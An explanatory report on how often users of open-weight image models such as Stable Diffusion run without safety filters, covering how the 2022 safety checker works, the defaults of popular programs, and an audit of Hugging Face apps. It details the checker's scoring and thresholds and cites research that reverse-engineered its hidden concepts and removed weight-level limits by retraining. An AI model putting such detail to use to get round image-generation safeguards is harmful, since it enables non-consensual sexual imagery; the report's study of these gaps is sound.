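# How Often Users of Open-Weight Image Models Disable the Built-In Safety Checks

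## What the built-in checks are, and what counts as disabling one

An open-weight image model makes pictures from written descriptions, and anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it on their own machine. The best-known family is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022. Version 1 came with a separate program, the safety checker, which checks each finished picture and replaces any it classifies as sexually explicit with a black image. Both programs run on the user's computer, so the user can run the model without the checker.

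How often users disable the built-in safety check matters to a dispute over open releases. A developer who publishes a model capable of explicit pictures can cite the check as a precaution, but it does little good if it rarely runs. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how many users disable it. The available evidence comes from software defaults, code, model-sharing sites, forum threads and controlled tests, and most of it measures something related to that figure rather than the figure itself. The rate also depends on the definition of "disable", which can change it from 6% to 66% for the same group of users.

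### How an image model and its filters fit together

*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists three main trained parts of Stable Diffusion: a text encoder, a U-Net and a variational autoencoder (VAE). The text encoder turns the user's description, the prompt, into numbers. The U-Net, a network of about 860 million parameters in version 1.5, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, each guided by the encoded prompt. It works on a compressed version of the image, which the VAE then expands to full size.

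A filter can run before or after the model generates a picture. A prompt filter reads each request and refuses some of them, while an output check examines the finished picture. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) describes the trade-off. A list of forbidden words takes little computing power, but any prompt filter can check only the text, and some models occasionally produce an explicit picture from a harmless request. An output check judges the picture itself and is more accurate, but the computer must first use time and processing power to finish a picture that it may then throw away.

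*DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) divides filters into those that use text, the image or both. It puts the Stable Diffusion checker in the last group, which can mislead because the text is a set of phrases the developers fixed in advance, and the checker never reads the user's prompt.

### The Stable Diffusion 1 checker, step by step

The checker is stored separately from the model's other components. In the *stable-diffusion-v1-4* repository from CompVis, the Munich research group that helped create the model, it has its own folder beside those for the text encoder and the U-Net. Its main file is 1.22 gigabytes, nearly all of which is a general-purpose image-recognition network. The part that defines what to block is tiny, consisting of twenty lists of numbers and a threshold for each.

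The model was released without a description of how its checker worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked it out from the code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The checker first turns the finished picture into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, using the image encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can also turn a phrase into a vector of the same length, and its training moves that vector closer to the vectors of pictures the phrase describes. The developers used CLIP to encode 17 short phrases for content they wanted to block, and stored the vectors in the checker.

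The checker then computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each of the 17 concept vectors. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. The thresholds are low because CLIP usually gives low similarities between a picture and a phrase, even when the phrase fits.

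Three further vectors represent what the code calls "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. A match with one of them makes the test on the 17 sexual concepts slightly stricter but does not black out the picture by itself.

In the code, a copy of which is in Hugging Face's *safety checker* (Hugging Face is the company whose website hosts most open-weight models), the score of a picture on concept *i* is

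$$s_i = \frac{p \cdot c_i}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert} - t_i + a$$

where *p* is the picture's vector, *c_i* the concept's vector, *t_i* its threshold and *a* an adjustment. The adjustment is 0.01 if the picture has matched a special-care concept and 0 otherwise. If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the program overwrites the whole picture with black. (The pseudocode that Rando and colleagues print has the two values of the adjustment the wrong way round. Their description in words is right.)

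The arithmetic is easier to follow with two numbers per vector instead of 768. Suppose the concept is (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.20, and the picture is (1, 5). Their cosine similarity is 1 divided by the square root of 26, or about 0.196. Subtracting the threshold gives a score of −0.004, so the user sees the picture. If the picture also matches a special-care concept, the adjustment raises the score to 0.006 and the user sees a black image instead. A picture at (1, 4) has a similarity of about 0.243, so it is replaced with a black image with or without the adjustment.

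An adjustment of 0.01 is large because the thresholds span only 0.04. According to a comment in the code, raising the value makes the filter stronger but also makes it block more harmless pictures. Anyone who installs the checker accepts the developers' chosen balance between missing harmful pictures and blocking harmless ones.

Rando and colleagues tried to identify the 17 phrases by running long lists of words through the same CLIP encoder and looking for vectors that matched the stored ones. They recovered 15 exactly and came close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. None covered violence or gore, so the checker let violent pictures through, including those of children, because the special-care rule only tightens the test for sexual content. The checker also placed no limit on realistic pictures of real people.

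That coverage limits what any figure on disabling could mean. Switching off the checker changes nothing for someone making violent images or political fakes, since it would not have blocked them. Switching it off does matter for sexual pictures, but the checker measures only how close a picture is to phrases about nudity, so it can't distinguish a nude painting of nobody in particular from a sexual picture of a real person made without consent. It also blocks some harmless pictures. In one informal trial by Rando and colleagues, it blacked out 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, and none when they replaced his name in the request with Joe Biden or "a man".

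Rando and colleagues also criticized the documentation. The developers had published the concepts only as vectors, and as of September 2022 the checker had no model card, the standard page that describes what a model does and where it fails. Someone building an app for children could not have learned from the release that the checker ignored gore. According to natolambert, in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit words. The researchers considered this a fair point but thought the disadvantages outweighed it, citing the old rule in computer security that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its parts. A model card appeared later, but in Ozoani's copy, *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, several entries,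 including hardware, software and citation, still read "More information needed".

Stability AI first announced a release to researchers on 10 August 2022 and opened the model to everyone twelve days later. Rando and colleagues found that the developers added the checker to the code only three days before the public release, so the researchers' release had no checker for most of that period.

### Checks beside the model and limits inside it

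The model does not depend on the checker, which runs after the picture has been generated and only determines whether the picture is shown or blacked out. Wu and colleagues stress that the checker works independently of the Stable Diffusion models and played no part in training them. They relied on that independence when they used the version 1 checker to assess pictures from three generations of the model. A safeguard is a removable check if it runs alongside a model that works just as well without it.

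Whether a user can remove the check depends on who runs the code. A hosted service is a website that runs the model on the operator's computers, so users can send it prompts but can't reach the check. On a home computer, the owner controls the check like any other program. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filters of this kind can be very valuable to release with an open-weight model but are "trivial" for users to disable, so they leave them out of their list of safeguards suited to open models. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the same judgement about the Stable Diffusion checker in *Video Deepfake Abuse*.

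Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a safety classifier, "included by default in the overall software package", to remove pictures that "may not be desired by the model user". It added that users could readily adjust the classifier's parameters. Read literally, this describes a convenience for users who would rather not see explicit pictures, and turning it off, like turning off a spam filter, doesn't defeat anything. The text that natolambert added to the model card is firmer and closer to a condition of use, since it describes the model as intended for use with the checker. Later arguments over whether the check was ever a real safeguard stem partly from these two descriptions.

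Developers can instead build the limit into the weights. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) proposes one method of this type and compares it with several others. Developers can filter explicit pictures out of the training data before training, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2. They can train a finished model further so that it loses a particular concept, which is called erasure or unlearning. Or they can retrain the text encoder so that its output for an explicit request no longer leads to an explicit picture. With any of these methods, the limit is part of the file that people download, so there is no separate program to leave out.

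Someone can remove such limits by training the model again on explicit pictures, which takes data, computing power and some expertise. Kamachee and colleagues say that a model trained on filtered data can always learn to make explicit content after enough further training, and that most current unlearning methods are brittle. They also cite more resistant methods, including one from 2025 that withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on explicit images while the model could still learn from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues conclude that practical defences can only hope to make harmful retraining "sufficiently onerous".

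One person can do that work for thousands of others, though, by retraining a model and uploading the result for them to download. Kamachee and colleagues regard these derivative models (versions that someone other than the original developer has trained further, merged or repackaged) as a major contributor to misuse, ahead of the originals. So the effort needed to defeat a safeguard in the weights is a poor guide to how many people use a model without it. The same is true of a removable check, which takes little effort to disable.

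Developers now tend to use both sorts of safeguard. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the safeguards for FLUX.2, a current family of open-weight image models. The company filters its training data, then trains the model further to suppress certain concepts. It supplies filters for people who run the model themselves, and the licences on its most capable open models require them to use filters. It also runs filters on its own hosted service. The company reports that, in tests with an outside firm, Cinder, the further training cut what it counts as vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models. Those tests did not measure how the models hold up against deliberate retraining. The company acknowledges that others can deploy its models without its oversight or appropriate safeguards. On a private machine, FLUX.2's filters are in much the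 same position as the 2022 checker, except that some of the licences require filters.

### Three ways to end up without a check

The simplest case, and the ordinary sense of disabling, is a person deliberately switching off a checker that was running in their program.

When a program's developers leave out the checker, users generate images without it from the start and may never learn that it existed. Any decision to omit it was the developers', not the users'.

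A person may also pick a derivative model that lacks the original developer's safety checker because whoever retrained or repackaged the model left it out. The user may have chosen the model because it was unfiltered or because it draws good landscapes, but the download looks the same in either case.

All three lead to unfiltered use, meaning pictures made with no working check, but they reflect very different user intentions. Changing the thresholds, which Stability AI invited people to do, is an in-between case because it weakens or strengthens the check without removing it. It seems best to count this as disabling only when the change leaves the check unable to block anything.

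An invented example shows how much the resulting rates can differ. Suppose 100 people make pictures with the same model. Sixty use a program with no check. Twenty use a programming library where the check is on by default, and six of them turn it off. The other twenty use a hosted service with a locked check.

| What they use | Users | Turned the check off | Make unfiltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
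| Program with no check | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Library with the check on | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Hosted service, check locked | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 6 | 66 |

Unfiltered use is 66%, but only 6% of users disabled a check. Among the twenty users who had a check and could turn it off, 30% did so. All three figures are correct, so someone arguing for or against open releases could quote whichever one supports their case.

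The 66% figure is the most useful for judging the check as a precaution, because it measures how often the precaution is absent. The 6% looks reassuring only because most people in the example had no check to disable. The 30% comes nearest to measuring what people do when they have the choice, but it describes people who use a programming library, and it would be rash to apply it to everyone else. If the makers of the popular program added a check, on by default, and its sixty users disabled it at the same rate as the library's users, unfiltered use would fall from 66% to 24%. It might fall much less if many of the sixty had picked that program because it lacked a check.

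Derivative models complicate the numbers further. If four of the fourteen library users who left the setting alone had loaded a derivative with no checker, unfiltered use would rise to 70%, but the number of people who disabled something would stay at six. The third rate would still be 30% if those four count as having had a choice, but 37.5% (six out of sixteen) if they don't.

The rate also depends on whether it counts people or pictures. If each of the 66 unfiltered users in the original example makes 50 pictures a month and each of the other 34 makes ten, 91% of the pictures are unfiltered. Heavy users are probably more likely to run their own software, so the rate per picture may well be higher than the rate per person, but this is a guess, and there is no data to settle it.

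### Why there is no count

A hosted service could calculate these rates from its own logs, but there are no logs to collect when a model runs on a private computer. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models generally cannot be monitored centrally, and that researchers struggle to track even how widely the models spread, let alone how people use them.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library and the main one for running these models, sends some usage data to the company. According to Hugging Face's *Installation* page for the library, this data consists of the version numbers of Diffusers and PyTorch (the software it is built on), the model or type of pipeline the user asked for, and the model's location if it is on Hugging Face's site. The list doesn't include whether the safety checker is on. The library sends nothing when someone loads a model from their own disk, and users can opt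 out altogether. Even a full copy of the data would only give a count of how often people loaded Stable Diffusion, without showing which of them had a check running. Download counts for the checker's own files wouldn't show this either, because a file can sit on a disk unused.

Central records exist for at least one unusual case, the AI Horde, a network of volunteers who lend their graphics cards to run models for other people through a shared coordinator. dbzer0's *State of the AI Horde* (2023) reported 11,475,183 images in a month, or about 356,000 a day. This gives a sense of the scale of volunteer-run image generation in early 2023, but the count doesn't show what share of the images went through a filter.

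Another approach is to work backwards from the images people make. If a site is full of explicit images, no working check stopped them. *Civiverse* (2024), a study of prompts and other data from the model-sharing site CivitAI, found that users there mostly preferred explicit content, and increasingly so. It cautions that these users are probably more technical than most, and that people who want explicit content may gather there because services like DALL·E and Adobe Firefly forbid it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, traced sexualised AI images of real people to the models that made them. Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL accounted for 42.4% of the images in one large category, but this doesn't show what share of Stable Diffusion users work without a check.

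Researchers could also ask users directly. The closest anyone has come is probably *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026), which reports interviews with 28 creators of AI-generated sexual content. Some started because running into a safety filter on a general-purpose tool made them curious, so a filter can help lead someone to unfiltered use. But the sample was small and recruited for making sexual content, so it can't show how common any of this is among everyone who makes images.

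Without data, expert opinions can differ. The specialists quoted above call removal trivial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove than those on closed ones, yet expects that many users "will not have the skill or incentive" to do it. These views are compatible, since most people never bother with many things that are easy to do. The report's remark also covers open-weight models of every kind and safeguards that take real work to undo, so it applies less to a check that a programmer may already have left out for the user.

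*Promptify* (2023), a paper on a tool for writing better prompts, reports interviews with six people who had posted repeatedly on Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum. Two were professional artists, two were hobbyists and two were novices. All six ran AUTOMATIC1111 on their own graphics cards, and they attributed the program's popularity to its easy installation and support for many other tools. Six people are too few to prove much, but if they are typical, the decisions AUTOMATIC1111's developers made about the safety check before users installed the program may matter more than the users' own.

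## Whether popular programs ship with the check on

Most people leave most of a program's settings alone, so the default is probably the best available clue to whether its users have a working check. It is a poorer clue to what they want, because someone who uses a program with no check may dislike filters or may never have heard of them.

AUTOMATIC1111's web interface and ComfyUI, the two most popular programs for running image models at home, come without a check. Services that run a model on their own computers usually switch one on, at least for visitors to their websites. In Diffusers, Hugging Face's programming library, whether the check is on by default depends on the model.

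### AUTOMATIC1111's web interface

The program usually called AUTOMATIC1111, after its developer's pseudonym, lets people run Stable Diffusion in their browser without writing code. Ecosyste.ms' *AUTOMATIC1111/stable-diffusion-webui*, an entry in a database of open-source projects, dates the program's page on the code-sharing site GitHub to 22 August 2022, the day Stability AI released the model to the public.

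The program once offered the Stable Diffusion 1 safety checker as an option. AUTOMATIC, in *remove NSFW filter and its dependency*, deleted the code that ran the checker and the setting that controlled it. (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual or otherwise explicit content.) The deleted lines show that the setting was off by default, so anyone who installed the program shortly before the deletion and left the setting alone was already using it without a check.

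*Commit graph*, a log of changes to the program, dates the deletion to 10 December 2022. Twenty minutes earlier, the developer had set up an extension, or optional add-on, containing the same checker. The note on the deletion read, "if you still want it, find it in the extensions section". The developer also added a way for any extension to alter pictures after the model has made them, which the new extension needed.

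The note gives no reason for the change, but it mentions the filter's "dependency", meaning software that the filter needed. This was Diffusers, which the same change removed from the list of software that the program installs, so tidying up may have been part of the motive. The change made no difference to people who had never turned the check on. Those who wanted it had previously only needed to change a setting, but now had to know that an extension existed and install it.

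Few people seem to have gone to that trouble. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it and show approval. By late September 2023, the filter extension had 75 stars, while ControlNet, an extension for the same program that gives users more control over a picture's composition, had 13,058. By then, the filter extension's developer had not changed its code since the day it appeared.

Other developers have also made filters for the program. One that covers only parts of a picture had 101 stars in 2025 (Ecosyste.ms, *Stable Diffusion Web UI*), and an adjustable version of the official extension had 32 (Ecosyste.ms, *jovijovi / stable-diffusion-webui-nsfw-filter*). Together the three filters have 208 stars, about 0.14% of the main program's 149,170 in March 2025.

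People star a well-known program much more readily than a small add-on, and the counts come from different dates, so 0.14% is not a reliable estimate of the share of users who run a filter. ControlNet is a fairer comparison because it is also an add-on, and the three filters together have less than 2% of its stars. This is decent evidence that only a minority of the program's users were interested in filters, but it isn't enough to estimate how large that minority was.

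Some people did want the check. Ecosyste.ms' *automatic1111/stable-diffusion-webui-nsfw-censor issues and pull requests* lists nine requests and reports about the official extension, all still open. In the first, someone asked whether the developer could build the filter back into the main program, and it drew 11 comments, the most of any. One user asked how to apply the filter to requests sent by another program, as someone running a service for other people would do. Several others complained about accuracy, including one who reported black images 80% of the time. Nine entries are very few for an add-on to such a popular program, which is consistent with the extension's small number of stars.

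A newcomer could easily miss the extension. The program's introductory page, as Ecosyste.ms recorded it in March 2025, lists many features, including face repair and tiled textures, but mentions neither a content check nor the extension that provides one.

Star History's *AUTOMATIC1111/stable-diffusion-webui* (2026), from a site that tracks GitHub stars, lists 165,200 stars for the program on 1 November 2026. Star History's *CompVis/stable-diffusion* (2026) lists 73,600 for the original Stable Diffusion code, which includes the safety checker. The program, which has no check, has more than twice as many stars as the code it grew out of. Ease of use is a more likely explanation than the missing check, since the original code requires users to type commands.

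### ComfyUI

ComfyUI shows image generation as a diagram of connected boxes, or nodes, which users can rearrange. *ComfyUI Workshop* (Kosinski and ComfyAnonymous, 2025) demonstrates it with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which belongs to the generation of models the safety checker was made for. The last two nodes in the workshop's basic diagram expand the compressed image to full size and save it, with no safety check between them.

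ComfyUI users who want a safety check can install one from a third party. RunComfy's *Safety Checker* page describes a node, from a separate add-on pack, that replaces flagged pictures with black and lets the user adjust its sensitivity. Users have to add the node to a diagram, so even those who have installed the pack can run diagrams without it. ComfyUI users often share their diagrams, and whoever builds a popular one decides whether the people who copy it get a check.

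At the workshop, the presenters had prepared an anime example but decided not to run it on a conference screen. Kosinski explained that models retrained by the community could produce unsuitable pictures because of their training data. ComfyAnonymous, who created the program, added that a slightly broken model might produce nudity by accident. With no check running, the presenters had to judge the risk themselves, as anyone using the program at home must.

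Pictures made in ComfyUI can still come out blocked, as a 2026 dispute over the open-weight model Ideogram 4 shows. A user complained about it on Hugging Face, where Comfy Org, the company behind ComfyUI, hosts a copy of the model. *Censorship here is an unfunny joke*, the thread Hearmeman started, records a Comfy Org representative's reply that the censorship was "NOT from ComfyUI side". The company confirmed that the model had been through safety training, which puts the limit in the weights. It also said that the model produced the same output whenever a prompt departed from the structured format it expected, so some of the pictures that users took for censored may have come from harmless prompts in the wrong format. The user hoped that someone would "fix it", presumably by retraining the model, since ComfyUI had no check to switch off.

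ComfyUI is also one of the few programs whose makers publish user counts. Kosinski and ComfyAnonymous reported 3–4 million active users and 20,000 downloads a day in 2025, without explaining how they counted either. In April 2026, ComfyUI's makers reported 4 million users and more than 150,000 downloads a day.

These figures are hard to reconcile if each download comes from a new user. At 150,000 a day, downloads would exceed the entire reported user base within four weeks. Daily downloads also rose at least sevenfold in about a year, while the number of users barely changed. Updates, repeat installations and automated downloads by companies' servers could explain much of the difference.

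ComfyUI's 4 million users may not all make pictures on their own machines. The program also handles video, audio and 3D models, and some of its nodes send the work to a commercial service, which may run its own filters. The number of people who make still images locally in ComfyUI without a check could be well below 4 million, though it is unlikely to be small.

New users increasingly seem to choose ComfyUI over the older AUTOMATIC1111. *Top 100 · Stable Diffusion*, a ranking of GitHub projects, listed ComfyUI with 111,500 stars and AUTOMATIC1111 with 162,700 in May 2026. By early November, ComfyUI had gained 34,500 stars to reach 146,000, according to Star History's *Comfy-Org/ComfyUI* (2026), while AUTOMATIC1111 had gained only 2,500. Neither program includes a safety check, so switching between them doesn't make a user more or less likely to have one.

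### Programs that leave the choice to the user

InvokeAI, another program for running Stable Diffusion at home, had users choose during installation whether the check should be on by default and saved their choice, according to its November 2022 documentation, *NSFW Checker*. Users could change the setting later. When the check was on, it blurred flagged pictures and added a warning icon.

Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to measuring what people want, because every user chose whether to have the check. But the program saved each answer on the user's own computer, and InvokeAI has published no totals.

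The totals would have been hard to interpret anyway, because someone with an old graphics card might have declined the check without any interest in explicit pictures. InvokeAI's developers warned that the check needed 1.2 gigabytes of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 that Stable Diffusion 1.5 used. It would not run on cards with less than 6 gigabytes, and on other cards it reduced the maximum picture size. It also added about a second per image.

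The developers also objected to the name "safety checker" and preferred "NSFW checker", because the checker often missed violence and gore. They presented it mainly as protection for users who did not want to see explicit pictures, and as a precaution for anyone running a public server in a country where distributing such pictures might be illegal.

The company behind InvokeAI let home users decline the check, but it was stricter on its own hosted service. The child-safety organisation Thorn reports on the progress of companies that have signed up to its principles. Its *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) describes how Invoke monitored prompts sent to the service and warned, banned or reported users who tried to make abusive content. Invoke told Thorn that it had set the monitoring system to err towards false alarms.

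SD.Next, another program for home use, has an optional tool that can detect exposed body parts and blur or cover them. According to the documentation page, *NudeNet*, users can censor pictures "as desired (or not)". The tool can also label a picture as explicit without changing it, which would suit someone sorting a collection as well as someone avoiding nudity.

### Diffusers, where the default depends on the model

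Programmers use Diffusers to build their own image tools, so its defaults affect many people who have never heard of it. Each model on Hugging Face's site comes with a short configuration file listing the components that Diffusers loads. The file for Stable Diffusion 1 includes the safety checker, so the checker runs unless the programmer turns it off. Diffusers also requires a safety checker by default for Safe Stable Diffusion, a variant designed to produce less offensive content, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*.

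In samulik's forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a developer noticed that the configuration for Stable Diffusion 2.1 named no checker. Someone replied that anyone who wanted one would have to add it by hand. A programmer who followed the standard instructions would get a check with version 1 but not with version 2.1, without having decided either way.

Programmers who loaded version 2 may at first have seen a warning that it had no safety checker. *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker* (patrickvonplaten, 2022) changed a few lines in the model's files on 24 November 2022 so that the warning no longer appeared. The change came without an explanation, but a likely reason is that Stability AI had filtered explicit pictures out of version 2's training data, so the lack of a checker was deliberate and the warning would only have confused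 people.

A developer in the same thread tried to add the checker to a retrained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and unintentionally ended up without a working one. The copied code appeared to run normally, but the checker returned no verdict, even on very explicit pictures. The cause was an old version of Diffusers, and an update fixed it. The developer found the problem only by looking at the field where the verdict should have been. A less careful developer could have launched an app believing it had a filter.

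Another participant in the thread, whose startup generated large numbers of images, asked how much time the check would add, because the company lacked the resources to experiment. At InvokeAI's estimate of a second per image, the check would add ten seconds for a person making ten pictures, but more than 11 days of computing time for a company making a million.

Most newer models depart further from the 2022 arrangement. When Hugging Face added SDXL to Diffusers in 2023 and FLUX.1 in 2024, the standard pipelines for both had no safety checker component. Programmers can still run a separate classifier on the finished pictures, but they have to choose and connect it themselves.

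Black Forest Labs supplies filters for FLUX.2 but does not make them the default everywhere. The licences on the most capable versions require filters, but the company released the two smallest models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such requirement. Both belong to a series of four models that the company made for home computers and expects to be the most widely used there. The company also says that these four had the fewest vulnerabilities in its tests, so the models that people are most likely to run without a filter may also need one least.

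In further tests with the outside firm Cinder, Black Forest Labs found that ordinary moderation during use could nearly eliminate the vulnerabilities that remained after training. Whether users get that moderation depends on the software they use to run the model. Someone who loads FLUX.2 into ComfyUI gets the limits trained into its weights but has to add any filter separately.

With Ideogram 4 too, the only limit on ComfyUI users is in the weights. People who run many recent models at home therefore have no check to disable unless they, or whoever wrote their software, added one.

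### Services that run the model for the user

Replicate runs other developers' models for a fee. According to its *Safety checking*, the check is on for anyone who uses SDXL, FLUX or retrained versions of either through its website, but programmers who connect their own software to the service can turn it off. Replicate explains that the checker is sometimes too restrictive and that some programmers prefer their own. VModel, a similar service, has the same arrangement and describes it in nearly the same words.

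It matters that Replicate's website applies a check to retrained versions, because these often lack the original developer's check. The exception for programmers matters at least as much. One programmer who turns the check off may be building an app for thousands of people, who then have no check unless the programmer adds another. They can't change the setting themselves and may not know that the app uses Replicate.

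RunDiffusion rents out computers with AUTOMATIC1111 and ComfyUI already installed. RunDiffusion (2025) bans pornographic and sexually suggestive content throughout its service. It describes automatic blocking on its own platform and a built-in filter in FaceFusion, another program it hosts, but for AUTOMATIC1111 and ComfyUI it lists only rules for users to follow. A hosted program can therefore be covered by a strict policy and still lack an automatic check. However, the company can close a customer's account, which the maker of a program that people run on their own computers cannot do.

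The same program can also have different defaults in different places. In *Remove censorship*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a visitor complained that the filter on a public copy of AUTOMATIC1111's web interface blocked even a harmless picture of a girl in a swimsuit. The copy was a Space, a small app on Hugging Face's site that visitors use in their browsers. The operator replied that without the filter "this space will not exist", and another user pointed out that other copies on the site ran without one. The operator evidently felt responsible for what strangers made, and someone running the program alone at home has less reason to feel that way.

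The AI Horde, the volunteer-run network, once lost its filter by accident. According to dbzer0's *NSFW filter is back!*, volunteers had moved to new software that did not include it. Volunteers who did not want to make explicit pictures relied on the filter to block them, while those who did not mind could list words that would activate it.

After restoring the filter, dbzer0, the network's founder, wrote that nobody now had a reason to stay on the old software. This suggests that some volunteers had put off updating so they could keep the check. Their position was unusual because strangers' requests determined what their computers produced. The restored filter needed extra graphics memory, and dbzer0 advised volunteers whose machines crashed to take on less work.

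At the same time, dbzer0 added a system that detected certain combinations of words in prompts, recorded the request and flagged the sender's account and IP address. This system operated regardless of volunteers' preferences about nudity. The network still has both kinds of control. AI Horde's current FAQ mentions a prompt filter and an AI system against child sexual abuse material, and includes a question about why some pictures are censored even when the user has asked for explicit ones.

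Livepeer, a network that pays the owners of graphics cards for processing work, added the Stable Diffusion checker in May 2024. In *feat(text-to-image): integrate NSFW safety checker*, rickstaa (2024) first made it an option that told users when a picture was explicit, but the developers switched it on by default before the change was final. The 2022 checker was therefore still in use long after AUTOMATIC1111 had dropped it.

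Hosted services can also count requests. The model-sharing site Civitai runs its own image generator and filters both prompts and finished pictures. According to Portnoff, between April 2024 and January 2025 Civitai counted 252,511 prompts that broke its rules against sexual images of children. Civitai put these at 0.027% of all requests, which implies a total of about 935 million. The figures cover only attempts that Civitai detected on a service with known filters. People who want such images have good reason to go elsewhere, so the percentage can't be applied to home users.

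### The defaults compared

The table gives the most recent default supported by evidence. "Who decides" means the person or company that can turn a check on or off.

| Program or service | Default | Who decides | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMATIC1111 | No check; optional extension since December 2022 | User | 165,200 stars (November 2026) |
| ComfyUI | No check; third-party add-on | User | 4 million users (April 2026); 146,000 stars (November 2026) |
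| InvokeAI, at home | Installer asks (November 2022) | User | No figure |
| SD.Next | Optional tool | User | No figure |
| Diffusers with Stable Diffusion 1 | Check on | Programmer | No figure |
| Diffusers with Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL or FLUX.1 | No check | Programmer | No figure |
| Replicate, website | Check on for SDXL, FLUX and retrained versions | Replicate | No figure |
| Replicate, through other software | Check on, but optional | Programmer | No figure |
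| AI Horde | Depends on the volunteer; separate filters against child abuse material | Volunteers and the network | 11.5 million images in a month (early 2023) |
| Livepeer | Check on (May 2024) | Programmer or user | No figure |
| Civitai's generator | Prompts and pictures filtered | Civitai | About 935 million requests (April 2024 to January 2025) |

The sizes can't be added together or ranked, because they are counts of different things. Stars are a particularly poor measure of how many people use a program. Many users have no GitHub account, some people star projects they never install, and stars usually remain after people stop using a program. The same person can also star both AUTOMATIC1111 and ComfyUI.

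ComfyUI is the only program here with both a user count and a star count, and its figures show that stars give only a rough estimate of users. In 2025 it had 3–4 million users and 78,000 stars, or 38 to 51 users per star. The spring 2026 figures give about 36. At that ratio, AUTOMATIC1111 would have nearly 6 million users, but many of its stars date from years when it had less competition, and some of those users have surely moved to ComfyUI.

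According to the table, someone who installs either of the two leading home programs and changes nothing will make pictures with no working check. Unfiltered use must therefore be the norm in both, unless a large share of their users have added a check. The filter extensions for AUTOMATIC1111 have few stars, which suggests that no large share of its users has done so.

This doesn't mean that most of these people want explicit pictures or have disabled anything. Nearly all ComfyUI users could truthfully answer in a survey that they had never disabled a safety filter, even if hardly any of them had one running.

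## An audit of apps and user requests on Hugging Face

Someone who uses an image model through a Space, one of Hugging Face's browser apps, has even less control over the safety check than someone who installs ComfyUI. The app's author decides whether to include a check, and visitors can't change that. Spaces are also free and need no installation, so people who would never set up a program at home can use image models.

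In the earlier example of 100 users, the twenty on a hosted service all had a safety check they could not disable. If they had instead used Spaces with no check, unfiltered use would have risen from 66% to 86%, but the number of people who had disabled a check would have stayed at six.

Spaces are easier to study than home programs because researchers can read the source code of public Spaces and set up their own apps. In *Unmoderated by Design*, written for the European nonprofit technology watchdog AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited the code of popular Spaces, tested the models behind some of them and logged what visitors asked of decoy apps they had set up. They studied non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual pictures of a real person made or shared without consent. They take no position against pornography as such.

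They also write that people who make these pictures now typically use hosted tools rather than run models on their own computers. They give no figure for this. If they are right, the choices of app authors matter more to this kind of abuse than the default settings of programs run at home.

### Checks in the apps' code

On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to search the source code of the Spaces that produced images or video for any moderation of user inputs or app outputs. Only 3% of the audited Spaces had code that checked the output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures.

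In a 2026 letter to Hugging Face on the letterhead of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan says the audit covered nearly 500 Spaces, and 3% of that is about 15 apps. Hugging Face hosted 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, so the audit covered a tiny fraction of them, although the most-liked ones presumably get far more than their share of visitors.

Few apps had a safety check, and most of those that did used the Stable Diffusion 1 safety checker, nearly four years after its release. In the example Bouchaud and Semenzin print, the app runs the checker on a picture before returning it and asks the user to try another idea if the picture is flagged.

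The researchers acknowledge that a language model can misread code, but the errors would have to be very large to change the result. The true share would be 6% if GLM-5.2 missed half of the checks, and still only 15% if it missed four out of five.

Checks that don't appear in an app's code are a bigger problem for the audit. A developer who loads Stable Diffusion 1 through Diffusers gets a working safety check without writing any code for it. Most newer models come without a check, so the problem should be confined to older apps, but the sample may well include some of these because ranking Spaces by likes favours apps that have had longer to collect them.

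An app may also send each request to an outside company that runs the model and applies its own filter. Replicate, for example, applies one unless the programmer turns it off. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) lists four parties that may be separate: the platform, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company that runs the model. The audit covered only the app developer's part.

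Other errors inflate the count of working checks, because a check can be present in the code and do nothing. The developer who copied a checker, for example, found that it never returned a verdict. The 3% is therefore a fair estimate of how often developers of popular apps included a check, but a rougher estimate of how often visitors had a working one.

The audit doesn't estimate how often anyone disabled a safety check. Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026), citing the magazine *Wired*, reports Bouchaud as saying that only developers can add safeguards to these apps and that most prefer not to. The code shows that they didn't add any, but not whether they preferred it that way. A developer who builds a demo around a recent model by following the standard instructions gets no check, and may never have thought about it.

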